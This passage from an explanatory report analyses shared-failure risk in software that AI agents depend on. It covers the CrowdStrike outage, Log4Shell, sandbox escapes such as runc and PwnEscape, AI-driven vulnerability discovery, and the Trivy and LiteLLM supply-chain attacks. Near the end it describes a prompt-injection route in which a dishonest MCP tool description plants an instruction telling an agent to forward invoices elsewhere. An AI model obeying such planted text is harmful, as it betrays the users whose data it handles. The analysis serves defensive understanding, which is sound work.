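Some of the fixes addressed this specific bug. Within eight days, CrowdStrike was using a tool that compares the number of fields in a template with the number of inputs whenever engineers build the sensor. The company also corrected the number of inputs to 21 and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the input list. It now tests a specific pattern in every field of every template, and it tests each new piece of content instead of relying on a test of the first one.

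Other changes limit the damage from faults nobody has thought of yet. CrowdStrike now releases content in stages, starting with a small group of machines and widening only if they keep working. Its vice president Adam Meyers told Congress that the company monitors each stage and can reverse the change, SecurityWeek reported. If the July update had gone first to 1% of the machines it eventually crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

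CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a sensor that can detect repeated crashes and put the machine into safe mode automatically. This addresses the slow repairs of 2024, though a published description doesn't show that the sensor would work in another large failure. Customers can also set separate update schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or keep a system on a fixed version of the content. heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that delaying updates also carries risk. A hospital that waits a day for others to test an update goes that day without protection against the attacks it was meant to detect.

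CrowdStrike kept its software in the kernel, arguing that security products must be able to counter attackers who operate there. It says it will move functions out as Microsoft provides equally effective alternatives. The fixes make a faulty update less likely to reach many machines, but for now such an update could still crash the machines it reaches.

### Log4Shell: a flaw that nobody could locate

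Log4j is a free library for Java programs that records what a program is doing, such as who logged in or which requests failed. It was convenient and worked well, so developers built it into thousands of software packages. A small group of volunteers maintains it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit. In 2013 they accepted a contributor's proposal for a feature that lets the library fetch information from elsewhere. The feature unintentionally allowed attackers to take control of a machine by getting certain text into a program's log.

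Nobody reported the Log4j flaw for eight years. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board describes what followed in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately to Apache on November 24, 2021. Apache develops its software in public, so the repair was visible in its code before most users could install it. The flaw became public on December 9, and Apache released the repaired version the next day. Within five days, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw.

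#### Why organizations could not find their own copies

Organizations usually acquired Log4j as part of other software, without choosing it. The furniture maker might buy an accounting package built with a reporting tool that contained Log4j, and neither it nor the accounting company would necessarily know. The board found that common scanning methods had trouble detecting copies nested this way. Apache could not warn users directly because it does not track who uses its software.

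The board spoke to groups representing organizations that already used software bills of materials, which list the components in a product and should solve this problem. None reported having used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The lists described components inconsistently, often left out version numbers and were hard to process automatically. Many organizations had to wait for their vendors to investigate. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up a public catalog of affected products, and outside researchers contributed to it.

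Organizations that found their copies of Log4j and promptly installed the first upgrade had to keep upgrading. Researchers discovered further flaws as they examined the software more closely, and Apache released three more upgrades by the end of December. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly a year's work for 16 people.

#### The harm observed and the copies that remain

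By July 2022, the board had learned of no significant Log4j attacks on critical infrastructure, though it had expected to find serious damage. It concluded that exploitation had generally been lower than many experts predicted. Some attacks did succeed. One security company told the board it had investigated several ransomware cases that used the flaw in early 2022.

The board qualified this finding because many organizations kept no records of attacks through Log4j, most reporting was voluntary, and no authoritative source collected the cases. Heavy scanning by well-meaning researchers also made real attacks harder to recognize. The finding is good evidence that Log4Shell did not cause a visible catastrophe in its first seven months, but much weaker evidence about break-ins that went unnoticed. It also does not show how much damage Log4Shell would have done if thousands of people had not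 worked through the December holidays to repair their systems.

The board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain for "perhaps a decade or longer". Later download figures are consistent with that forecast. According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025), developers downloaded Log4j from Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, nearly 300 million times in 2025. About 13% of those downloads, or 40 million, still contained the flaw. SC Media reported that Sonatype's earlier research put the share at 40% in 2022 and 13% almost three years after the flaw's discovery, so progress seems to have stalled.

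Download counts are an imperfect measure, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times and a downloaded file may never run in a live service. But data from running software point to a similar level. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites measurements by Contrast Security in late 2024, in which 12% of Java applications used vulnerable versions. Both companies sell products that help with the problem, and their customers may not be typical.

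Some of the remaining copies were added after 2021. Tenable found that by October 2022, Log4Shell had returned to 29% of vulnerable machines and other assets after their owners had completely removed it. Sonatype blames habits such as never revisiting a library once the program works, as well as libraries that come in with other libraries and have no clear owner. A safe version has existed since December 2021, but nobody can make every developer use it.

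### What set the damage

| | CrowdStrike | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or attack | Accident | Accidental flaw that attackers exploited |
| Pushed or latent | Pushed to all customers at once | Latent in installed software since 2013 |
| Minutes or years | 78 minutes to spread, about ten days to repair | Eight years unreported, perhaps a decade or longer to remove |
| Visible or hidden | Machines crashed in plain sight | Copies hidden inside other products |

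CrowdStrike's update caused far more visible disruption than Log4Shell, even though it hit fewer than one Windows machine in a hundred and Log4Shell affected almost every organization with a network. One reason is that the update did damage wherever it arrived, whereas an attacker had to find and exploit each vulnerable copy of Log4j. The other is that so many of CrowdStrike's users ran services that people could not do without for a day. The number of airlines or hospitals that depend on a shared component is therefore a better guide to its danger than its overall market share.

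How much a single fault could break depended on how deep the component's access went. If CrowdStrike's faulty code had run as an ordinary program, the sensor might have stopped, leaving the computers unprotected but working. Log4j had no special access to the operating system, but its flaw could give an attacker extensive control of the machine it ran on. The potential damage therefore depends on both what a component can crash by accident and what an attacker can reach through it.

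A central update channel can deliver repairs quickly, but it can also spread mistakes quickly. CrowdStrike's mistake was so damaging because the company could reach millions of machines within minutes. Apache had no such channel, so its fix for Log4j has still not reached everyone. If every copy of Log4j had updated itself from a central server, the flaw might have disappeared within days, but a bad release could then have broken thousands of products overnight. CrowdStrike's channel was of little use for repair once the affected machines could not start.

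### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The nearest equivalent of a CrowdStrike content update is a change to a hosted AI service. A vendor can change an agent's standing instructions, safety filters or underlying model on its own servers, and every customer may receive the change with their next request. Because much of this material is text or settings, a vendor might test it less strictly than code, as CrowdStrike did with its content. That would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake, because an agent acts on most of what it reads, and data can do as much harm as code when a program with extensive access acts on it.

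The free packages that agents depend on pose a risk much like Log4Shell. The furniture maker may not know which protocol library or gateway its agent's vendor uses, and the people who maintain a free package may not know who has installed it. Attackers compromised AI gateway software in 2026. Models that anyone can download are similarly hard to fix, because their developers have no complete list of users and cannot recall the copies. The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, knows which accounts use it and can replace it for all of them at once.

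Central control should also make many agent failures easier to repair than the CrowdStrike outage. If a new version of a hosted model fails, its developer can restore the old one without visiting customers' machines. Parametrix found that companies with cloud-based systems recovered faster in 2024 than those relying on physical computers. This advantage disappears if the fault is in a sensor or sandbox on the customer's own hardware. While a hosted service is down, its customers can do little except wait or switch to another.

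A more serious difference is that a faulty agent may keep working. The computers that crashed in July 2024 stopped working, so their users knew at once that something was wrong. An agent that misreads one kind of invoice could pay the wrong amounts for weeks before a clerk noticed. Restoring the previous version would prevent new errors but would not recover the money. Such a flaw could spread as fast as CrowdStrike's update and stay hidden as Log4Shell did. Its effects would probably be less uniform than those of either incident, since it would appear only on certain inputs and might not affect every user who submitted them.

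An outage of AI agents may also hit different organizations hardest than the CrowdStrike outage did. Parametrix warned insurers not to model cloud outages on the CrowdStrike case, because the healthcare companies it hit hard are less exposed to failures at the large cloud providers. For AI agents, the damage will depend on which organizations use them for work that cannot wait. Only 2% of British financial firms give agents a high degree of autonomy, which suggests that few organizations use them for such work without close supervision today, so staff can often take over. The doctor who went back to paper in 2024 still knew how to run a practice that way, but a company that has used agents to process its invoices for years might no longer employ anyone who can do it by hand.

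## Shared sandboxes

The furniture maker's agent writes its scripts after reading documents from outside the company, so whoever owns the machine that runs the scripts has to treat those scripts as possibly hostile. A sandbox must stop a script from reading or changing files on the host (the physical machine underneath), reaching other sandboxes on the same host, or contacting computers it doesn't need to contact. It should also keep one customer's script from using up the memory that other customers need.

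Programs normally reach files, memory and the network by sending requests, known as system calls, to the kernel. Linux, which runs most cloud servers, has more than 300 system calls, and a bug in the handling of one may let a program take over the machine. Sandbox designs differ mainly in which software handles these requests.

### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

A container is a group of programs that the host's kernel limits to certain files, processes and network connections. It has no kernel of its own, so it starts quickly and uses little memory. A small program called the container runtime sets up the restrictions and the kernel enforces them, so users have to trust both. A single kernel bug can be enough for a program to escape the container. Blocking some system calls reduces the risk, but according to the documentation of gVisor, a rival design, settings loose enough to run every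 customer's code leave most of the kernel exposed.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the sandboxed code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that handles every system call itself. Its developers wrote it from scratch in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. When the Sentry needs something from the host, it makes its own request from a short list of permitted ones. To break out, an attacker would need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach. The two kernels share no code, so gVisor has some of the diversity that Geer and colleagues recommended, inside a single wall. All gVisor users still depend on the same Sentry.

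Firecracker, free software from AWS, gives each sandbox a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls only that virtual machine. Firecracker itself, which imitates a disk and a network card, and KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, still separate the attacker from the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a companion program, the "jailer", that confines an attacker who gets past the virtual machine. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with about 2 million for the older program QEMU, according to CodeNote's blog post *Sandbox Services Compared*.

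| Design | What handles the program's requests | Code that every user must trust | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The container runtime and the host's kernel | Docker, Podman, Kubernetes |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, its file-handling helper and a small part of the host's kernel | Modal, Google's GKE Sandbox |
| Firecracker | A guest kernel | Firecracker, KVM and the host code behind the virtual disk and network card | E2B, CodeSandbox, Fly.io, Vercel Sandbox, AWS AgentCore |

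The examples for gVisor and Firecracker come from CodeNote and from LogRocket's *Comparing AI agent sandbox platforms*. They show that competing sellers of agent sandboxes often build on the same free software, though they don't cover the whole market. Some sellers also offer more than one design. Modal's *Best microVM Sandboxes for AI Code Execution* advertises both gVisor and virtual machines, with up to a million sandboxes running at once.

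Every design in the table relies on the host's Linux kernel, though to different degrees. A company that splits its agents between a gVisor service and a Firecracker service gains protection against a flaw in either product, but much less against a flaw in Linux.

### From one flaw to many customers

As with the PDF library, everyone who installs the same sandbox software gets the same flaws. Hosted sandboxes add a second danger, because one machine usually serves several customers and an attacker can rent a sandbox on it. Suppose that one sandbox in 1,000 is hostile and each host runs 200 sandboxes. The chance that a host has at least one hostile sandbox is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. This doesn't matter while the isolation between sandboxes holds, but once someone finds a way through it, nearly a fifth of the customers are exposed to an attacker on the same machine, however careful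 they have been with their own agents.

#### runc

Docker, Podman and Kubernetes start containers with the runtime runc by default, according to *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), a post from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. In November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three flaws that could each let a container take over its host, two of which affected every known version of runc.

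The attack required a container with unusual settings controlling which files were visible inside it. A service that started every sandbox from its own fixed template was therefore much safer than one that let customers or their agents supply templates. CNCF singled out hosts shared by several customers as being at risk, and warned that on Kubernetes an attacker might move from one machine to the whole cluster.

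The maintainers warned vendors about the flaws on October 16, then disclosed them publicly and released repaired versions on November 5. Red Hat released its repair for version 4.18 of OpenShift, its Kubernetes product, on November 27, according to the notice reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025). Vendors had 20 days to prepare before the flaws became public, and users of that OpenShift version then waited another 22 days for the repair. The CIRCL record lists no known exploitation as of November 6. It doesn't show when organizations installed the repair, which is usually the slowest step.

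The runc fix consisted of more than 20 patches, and an early version that some vendors received could stop containers from starting on busy machines. The maintainers' advisory, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), put the worst-case failure rate at around 3%. Rushing out a security patch can therefore cause an outage.

Using a different runtime would not necessarily have helped. Sarai wrote that crun and youki, two alternatives to runc, had similar flaws and that the mistakes were very easy to make. Knight and Leveson's students also made the same geometry errors without copying from each other.

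#### PwnEscape

In August 2026 the hosting company Vercel offered rewards from a $1 million fund to anyone who could break out of its sandboxes. The researcher Paulos Yibelo succeeded, and Vercel confirmed the flaw on October 3. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) attributed the flaw to KVM, as Vercel had. Intruder's later entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-99999* (2026), instead places it in the Linux code that handles internet traffic and dates it to kernel version 2.6.27, released in 2008. Firecracker's compact design could not prevent an attack on host code outside Firecracker. *gVisor's Security Model* had warned that a virtual machine is only as secure as the host software it exposes.

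According to *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), an advisory from AlmaLinux, a free version of Linux, the flaw let anyone in control of a virtual machine read the host kernel's memory or crash the host. Yibelo also took full control of a host, but only in a laboratory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported that the flaw let a virtual machine read host memory in Vercel's live sandboxes. Even this is serious, because a host's memory may contain other customers' data.

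All three current versions of AlmaLinux had the flaw. On October 16, the day after the flaw was officially published, patched kernels from AlmaLinux's developers were ready for testing but not for general use. Three days later, hosting companies had begun restarting their servers, and Debian, another Linux distribution, was publishing its patches (Guyot, 2026, *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*). Other services built on Firecracker could also be vulnerable, depending on their host kernels and network settings, but their customers generally had no way to check.

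Customers cannot repair a host themselves. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) describes a flaw in KVM that affected every Ubuntu release listed in the advisory, from 2014 to 2026, on hosts that let customers run virtual machines inside virtual machines. On such a host, another tenant could attack a customer whose own system was fully up to date. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026) says the flaw became public on July 4, 2026, and that Amazon Linux released its repairs from July 20 to 27, when two kernel versions had not yet been repaired.

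### Would a mathematically proved sandbox solve the problem?

Testing shows only that a program works on the inputs tested. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a precise specification on every input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. A sandbox with such a proof might seem safe for everyone to share.

The standard example is seL4, a kernel limited to a few essential functions, such as managing memory and passing messages between programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as the specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel or make it read past the end of a list, which was the error in CrowdStrike's sensor. Testing had found 16 faults in the code, and the verification found 144 more. Later proofs showed that the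 specification keeps programs apart if the system's owner sets the permissions correctly.

A proof of this kind would rule out many of the flaws that sandboxes have had, but it takes a lot of work. Klein and colleagues estimate that the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools, and Linux is far larger, with tens of millions of lines of code. An agent's sandbox also has to run ordinary Linux programs. It could run Linux as a guest on top of seL4, but the software that imitates disks and network cards would then need its own proofs.

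#### Outside the proof

The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the startup code and the small amount of assembly code were all correct. Later work removed the compiler from this list for some processors, but the assumption about hardware is harder to remove. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets from the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. A program could satisfy its specification and still leak data, because the specification didn't describe such effects. gVisor doesn't protect against such attacks either, and its documentation says much the same of virtual machines. Customers on three different designs may therefore share a weakness in one processor.

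The proof doesn't cover settings either. A kernel with a perfect proof will still let one customer read another's files if an administrator has given permission. LogRocket describes a settings failure at AWS AgentCore, which runs agents' code in Firecracker. AWS had promised a mode with no outside access, but researchers could still get data out through a network service the mode left open. They didn't have to break Firecracker, so a proof of Firecracker would not have stopped them.

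A specification can also be incomplete, as happened with Wi-Fi. Phones and routers agree on a secret key by exchanging four messages, and researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which weakened the encryption enough to expose traffic. The proof was still correct, since the attacker never learned the key, but nobody had required devices to install it only once. The mistake was in the standard that manufacturers followed, so almost every Wi-Fi device had some form of the weakness, even though many companies had written their own software.

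Two studies looked systematically for faults in verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate groups of servers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code connecting the system to the outside world, three in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The study found no errors in the protocols the proofs covered. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested eleven compilers with random programs. The errors it found in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in parts the proof didn't cover. The other compilers also had errors in the parts that are verified in CompCert.

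These studies support using verification to remove flaws, but they don't justify ignoring the risk of shared ones. A proof can make a sandbox much less likely to fail in a given year, but it doesn't make different users' failures independent, because every copy rests on the same assumptions. Users who took the proof as a complete guarantee may also have no second layer of protection if the sandbox fails.

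### AI searches for flaws on both sides

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected makers of important software early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before others had similar tools. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

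Sandboxes were among the targets. The model found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a widely used type of program that does the same job as Firecracker. Carlini and colleagues did not name the product. Its developers used a language that prevents memory errors, but such languages let programmers switch off the protection where code must deal directly with hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places. The model could not turn the flaw into a working escape, although crashing the host would have been easy.

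Attackers can use the same skills. An earlier Anthropic model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but say attackers may have the advantage at first. These are Anthropic's reports about its own product, though Microsoft's engineers independently found the model just as productive.

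#### Why a head start matters

Suppose a popular sandbox has 20 undiscovered flaws that each allow an escape, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding any given one. The chance of finding at least one is 64%. If the maintainers fix 18 of the flaws first, that chance falls to 10%. But if better tools also raise the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw to 30%, the chance of finding at least one goes back up to 51%. The maintainers have to find nearly every flaw because an attacker can use a single one to escape from every copy of a shared sandbox.

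The calculation treats all flaws as equally hard to find, which is probably too pessimistic. Similar tools are likely to find similar flaws, for the same reason that separately written programs fail on similar inputs. Maintainers who search with a powerful model before attackers have it will therefore tend to remove the flaws that attackers would have found. This is the strongest argument for Project Glasswing, and it is also why the project's benefit depends on how quickly the fixes follow.

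When Carlini and colleagues published their results, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, partly because people had to check the reports before passing them on. The investigative news organization ProPublica viewed a recording of a mid-May Microsoft meeting at which a manager said the model was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. In April the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, a product for sharing documents. The engineers were working toward May 31, when they expected the rest of the world to have caught up. In July Microsoft released patches for more than 600 bugs in one day, three times June's total, itself a record. SharePoint is not a sandbox, but small groups of volunteers are unlikely to do better than one of the world's largest software companies, which struggled to keep up.

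#### Copy Fail

Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel since 2017, allowed any program on a machine to gain full control of it. The researcher Taeyang Lee found the flaw with the help of AI, according to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). Schneier's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* lists AI agents in containers among the programs that were exposed because they share a kernel with their neighbors.

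Linux's developers learned of the flaw on March 23, 2026, and added a fix to the public code on April 1, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*. The researchers disclosed the flaw on April 29, and a working attack was soon public. A day after the disclosure, CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), an advisory from the EU institutions' security service, identified no major version of Linux with a fixed package ready to install. For four weeks, anyone who read the code could see the fix, as with Log4j, while users had nothing to install. Such gaps become more dangerous as models get better at working out an attack from a published fix, which Carlini and colleagues report Mythos Preview can do.

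According to AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026), AWS had updated its own version of Linux by May 13 but still had repairs scheduled for May 15 and May 19 on Fargate, a service that runs customers' containers. Fargate customers had to wait for AWS but did not have to do anything themselves. Organizations running their own machines could install the fix earlier if they noticed it and could tolerate a restart.

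Modified copies are even harder to reach with a fix. In April 2026 AWS fixed a flaw in Firecracker that Anthropic had reported. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), the flaw affected only users who had turned on an optional feature, and none of AWS's own services. AWS also asked anyone who maintained software derived from Firecracker to add the fix. A customer of a sandbox built on a modified copy may not know that it contains Firecracker, and AI tools can search Firecracker's public code for flaws that the copy still has.

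## Shared security scanners, gateways and protocols

Unlike a sandbox, which isolates code from the rest of a system, an analyzer needs access to what it inspects. A scanner that looks for leaked passwords, for example, must be able to read the files that might contain them. An analyzer that many organizations share can fail them all by missing the same attack, breaking the systems it monitors, or giving an attacker a way in.

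Programs that check digital signatures can all miss the same attack. A signature confirms that a release came from its maker and that nobody has altered it since. In October 2026 attackers took over the release system of LiteLLM, a widely used free AI gateway, and made it build and sign a malicious version, according to LiteLLM. The signature was genuine, so the check would have passed on every customer's machine, whichever vendor's checker they used.

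CrowdStrike's 2024 update is the best-known case of a monitoring tool breaking the systems it monitored, but even a simple health check can cause an outage. Many companies run LiteLLM under Kubernetes, which restarts any program that stops responding to health checks. LiteLLM reported that in April 2026, gateways that lost contact with their database typically froze for 30 to 120 seconds. Kubernetes then killed them, which turned a brief database fault into a full outage.

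Attackers who take over a security scanner can use the access its users gave it to get into its users' systems. This happened in March 2026 to Trivy, a free program that scans software for known vulnerabilities.

Adding a second scanner reduces missed attacks but makes a break-in through a scanner more likely. Suppose each scanner misses 10% of attacks and has a 1% chance per year of being taken over by an attacker. If their failures are independent, two scanners together miss only 1% of attacks, but the yearly chance that attackers take over at least one rises to about 2%. The benefit is usually smaller because many scanners rely on the same public lists of vulnerabilities. The extra risk depends on what each scanner can access.

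### From Trivy to LiteLLM

On March 19, 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Many projects run Trivy through a helper program that their build systems download by version label. The attackers also redirected 76 of the helper's 77 labels to malicious code, so even a project that requested an old version could receive the malicious code.

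The malicious code collected passwords and keys from the systems that ran it. The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, used stolen access to move from project to project. By March 20 they were publishing malicious versions of packages on npm, the main public store of JavaScript code. By March 23 they had reached KICS, a security scanner from the company Checkmarx. KICS had been running Trivy, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, so Trivy had given the attackers a way into a second scanner.

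LiteLLM also ran Trivy in the system that tested and published its software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three weaknesses in that system. It downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept permanent publishing credentials there. Trivy did not need those credentials but could read them, and Dholakia and Jaff believe this is how the attackers got them.

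At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers uploaded a malicious LiteLLM release to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and 13 minutes later they uploaded a second. Both stole credentials from the machines they ran on. The attackers did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so even careful reviewers of that code would have missed the attack, however many there were. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, points out that anyone who reviewed the code and assumed the package matched it was wrong.

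The AI company FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. It noticed the attack because one of the releases crashed a computer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) attributes the crash to a bug in the malware. Without that bug, the attack might have lasted longer. PyPI's staff quarantined LiteLLM, which stopped further downloads, and by 16:00 UTC they and the LiteLLM team had deleted the two releases. LiteLLM published a clean version on March 30. By then TeamPCP had put malicious versions of another Python package, Telnyx, on PyPI. Australian police later charged two men they allege are members of the group.

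The campaign cascaded between projects because each break-in supplied the credentials for later ones. It was also a common-cause failure among each project's users, who all downloaded the same malicious release.

#### How long the releases were available

Accounts of how long the exposure lasted differ widely. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* at 46 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* at about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

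PyPI's figure is the most credible, partly because PyPI imposed the quarantine and holds the records. Its other figures also rule out the shorter times. PyPI received the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine at 40 minutes would have come before anyone reported a problem. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious releases. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, far above the usual rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions of LiteLLM combined.

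The releases were therefore available for about two and a half hours. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC to check their systems, but downloads had stopped earlier, and the files had been permanently removed by then.

#### How many organizations it affected

LiteLLM's total downloads are a poor measure of the damage from its malicious releases. *When security scanners become the weapon*, by the security company Integrity360, puts the total at over 95 million a month, but that figure covers every version, nearly all of them harmless. The malicious releases account for about 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026) relayed a lower count of 46,996, which covered only 46 minutes.

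PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the latest version. The rest were pinned to older versions. This variety kept the malicious releases out of about half of the installations made during the attack, though nobody had planned it as a defense.

The number of victims was probably far smaller than 119,000. A contributor to the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* noted that mirrors, which keep copies of the whole store, download every package automatically, sometimes repeatedly. A company's build system may also download the same package many times a day. But a single download onto a machine that holds the keys to a company's entire cloud account could expose them.

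In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. An AI-generated summary from the OECD, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), adds a figure of 434,000 software pipelines, the automated processes that build and test programs. That is more than three times the number of downloads, so it must include something else, perhaps pipelines that reused a stored copy. The estimate of 2,500 is best understood as the number of organizations that had reason to change their passwords, not the number that were broken into. The malicious code is confirmed to have run at FutureSearch, which reported minimal damage and no leak of user data.

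### Why attackers want a gateway

A gateway that sends requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needs keys to all three, while an agent that uses one model needs only one provider's key. An attacker who breaks into the gateway therefore gets all three keys at once. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* makes this point about LiteLLM, which handles keys for every provider it connects to.

Thieves can easily make money from stolen keys by running AI models and leaving the owner with the bill. After the October attack, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models they could access, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

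*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key at all. The owners of those gateways could have changed the setting, but a default that many people leave alone works like a shared flaw, because an attacker who knows it can try it on every gateway.

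### How LiteLLM reached people who had not chosen it

Python packages often depend on other packages, which the installer fetches automatically. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM at the time of the attack. Of these, 88% allowed the malicious releases, and the other 283 had version limits that excluded them. Integrity360 lists several popular tools for building agents that install LiteLLM as a dependency, including CrewAI and OpenHands. A company whose agent vendor used one of these tools could have been running LiteLLM without knowing it, as many organizations had run Log4j.

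FutureSearch deliberately used LiteLLM in its own product to reach models from many providers. But it discovered the attack through a different copy, which came with an MCP plugin for the code editor Cursor. A list of the software FutureSearch had chosen would have included LiteLLM but not that copy.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, were safe in March because the image specified the exact version of each component. So people who chose LiteLLM as their gateway could be better protected than people who got it without choosing it.

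### The second attack

Seven months later, the official image gave no such protection. On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's release system published a malicious version both on PyPI and as a container image. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key for a platform where it ran AI agents. The company removed the file but never canceled the key.

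LiteLLM had given the platform an access token belonging to the owner of all its code so that the platform's agents could propose changes, although a token with narrower rights would have been enough. On October 10 an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that it could publish more often. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the token to remove the rule anyway.

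The malicious package stayed on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. The container images remained until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Martin reported about 49,000 downloads and wrote on October 26 that no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

After the March attack, LiteLLM began separating its scanner from its publishing system and replacing permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones. These sensible repairs addressed the attackers' route in through Trivy, but not an old key to an agent platform. As a result, LiteLLM's users faced another malicious release.

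### Flaws in one product and flaws in a standard

Changing vendors protects a company from flaws in the old vendor's code, but not always from flaws in the technology both vendors build on. There are examples of both kinds of flaw in MCP, the protocol that agents use to reach other software.

In September 2026 Shriki described a flaw in how the LiteLLM gateway handled MCP connections. The gateway could open a session for someone who presented a made-up access key, and Wiz confirmed that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of gateways reachable from the internet. The mistake was in LiteLLM's own code, so companies that used another gateway did not have this flaw, and switching to one would have removed it.

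In April 2026, the security firm OX Security reported a problem in the code library that Anthropic provides for vendors to add MCP to their products. MCP lets an agent start a tool on its own computer by running a command from its settings, and Anthropic's library ran whatever command it received. In LiteLLM, someone with an ordinary access key could add a tool and so choose the command that the gateway's computer would run. LiteLLM fixed this by limiting the feature to administrators.

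That fix protected only LiteLLM's users. A company that moved to another product built on the same library would still have had the weakness unless the new vendor had also fixed it. It was also unclear who was responsible for the weakness. The feature exists to run commands, so the library's developer can reasonably expect each product to control who supplies them, but it is just as reasonable for the makers of those products to expect the library to refuse dangerous commands.

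A weakness in the standard itself affects even vendors who write all their own code, as the Wi-Fi key flaw did. Under MCP, whoever provides a tool also writes a description of it in ordinary language, and the agent program normally passes this text to the model. A dishonest provider can hide an instruction in the description, such as to send a copy of every invoice to another address. Products that follow the standard will tend to pass it on, whoever made them. The harm can still vary, because some models are better at ignoring such instructions and some products ask a person before sending anything.

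A standard is slow to repair because every vendor has to adopt the new version, and old and new products have to work together in the meantime. Most agents in the AI Agent Index support the MCP standard, so a weakness in its design could affect far more agents than a bug in one gateway.

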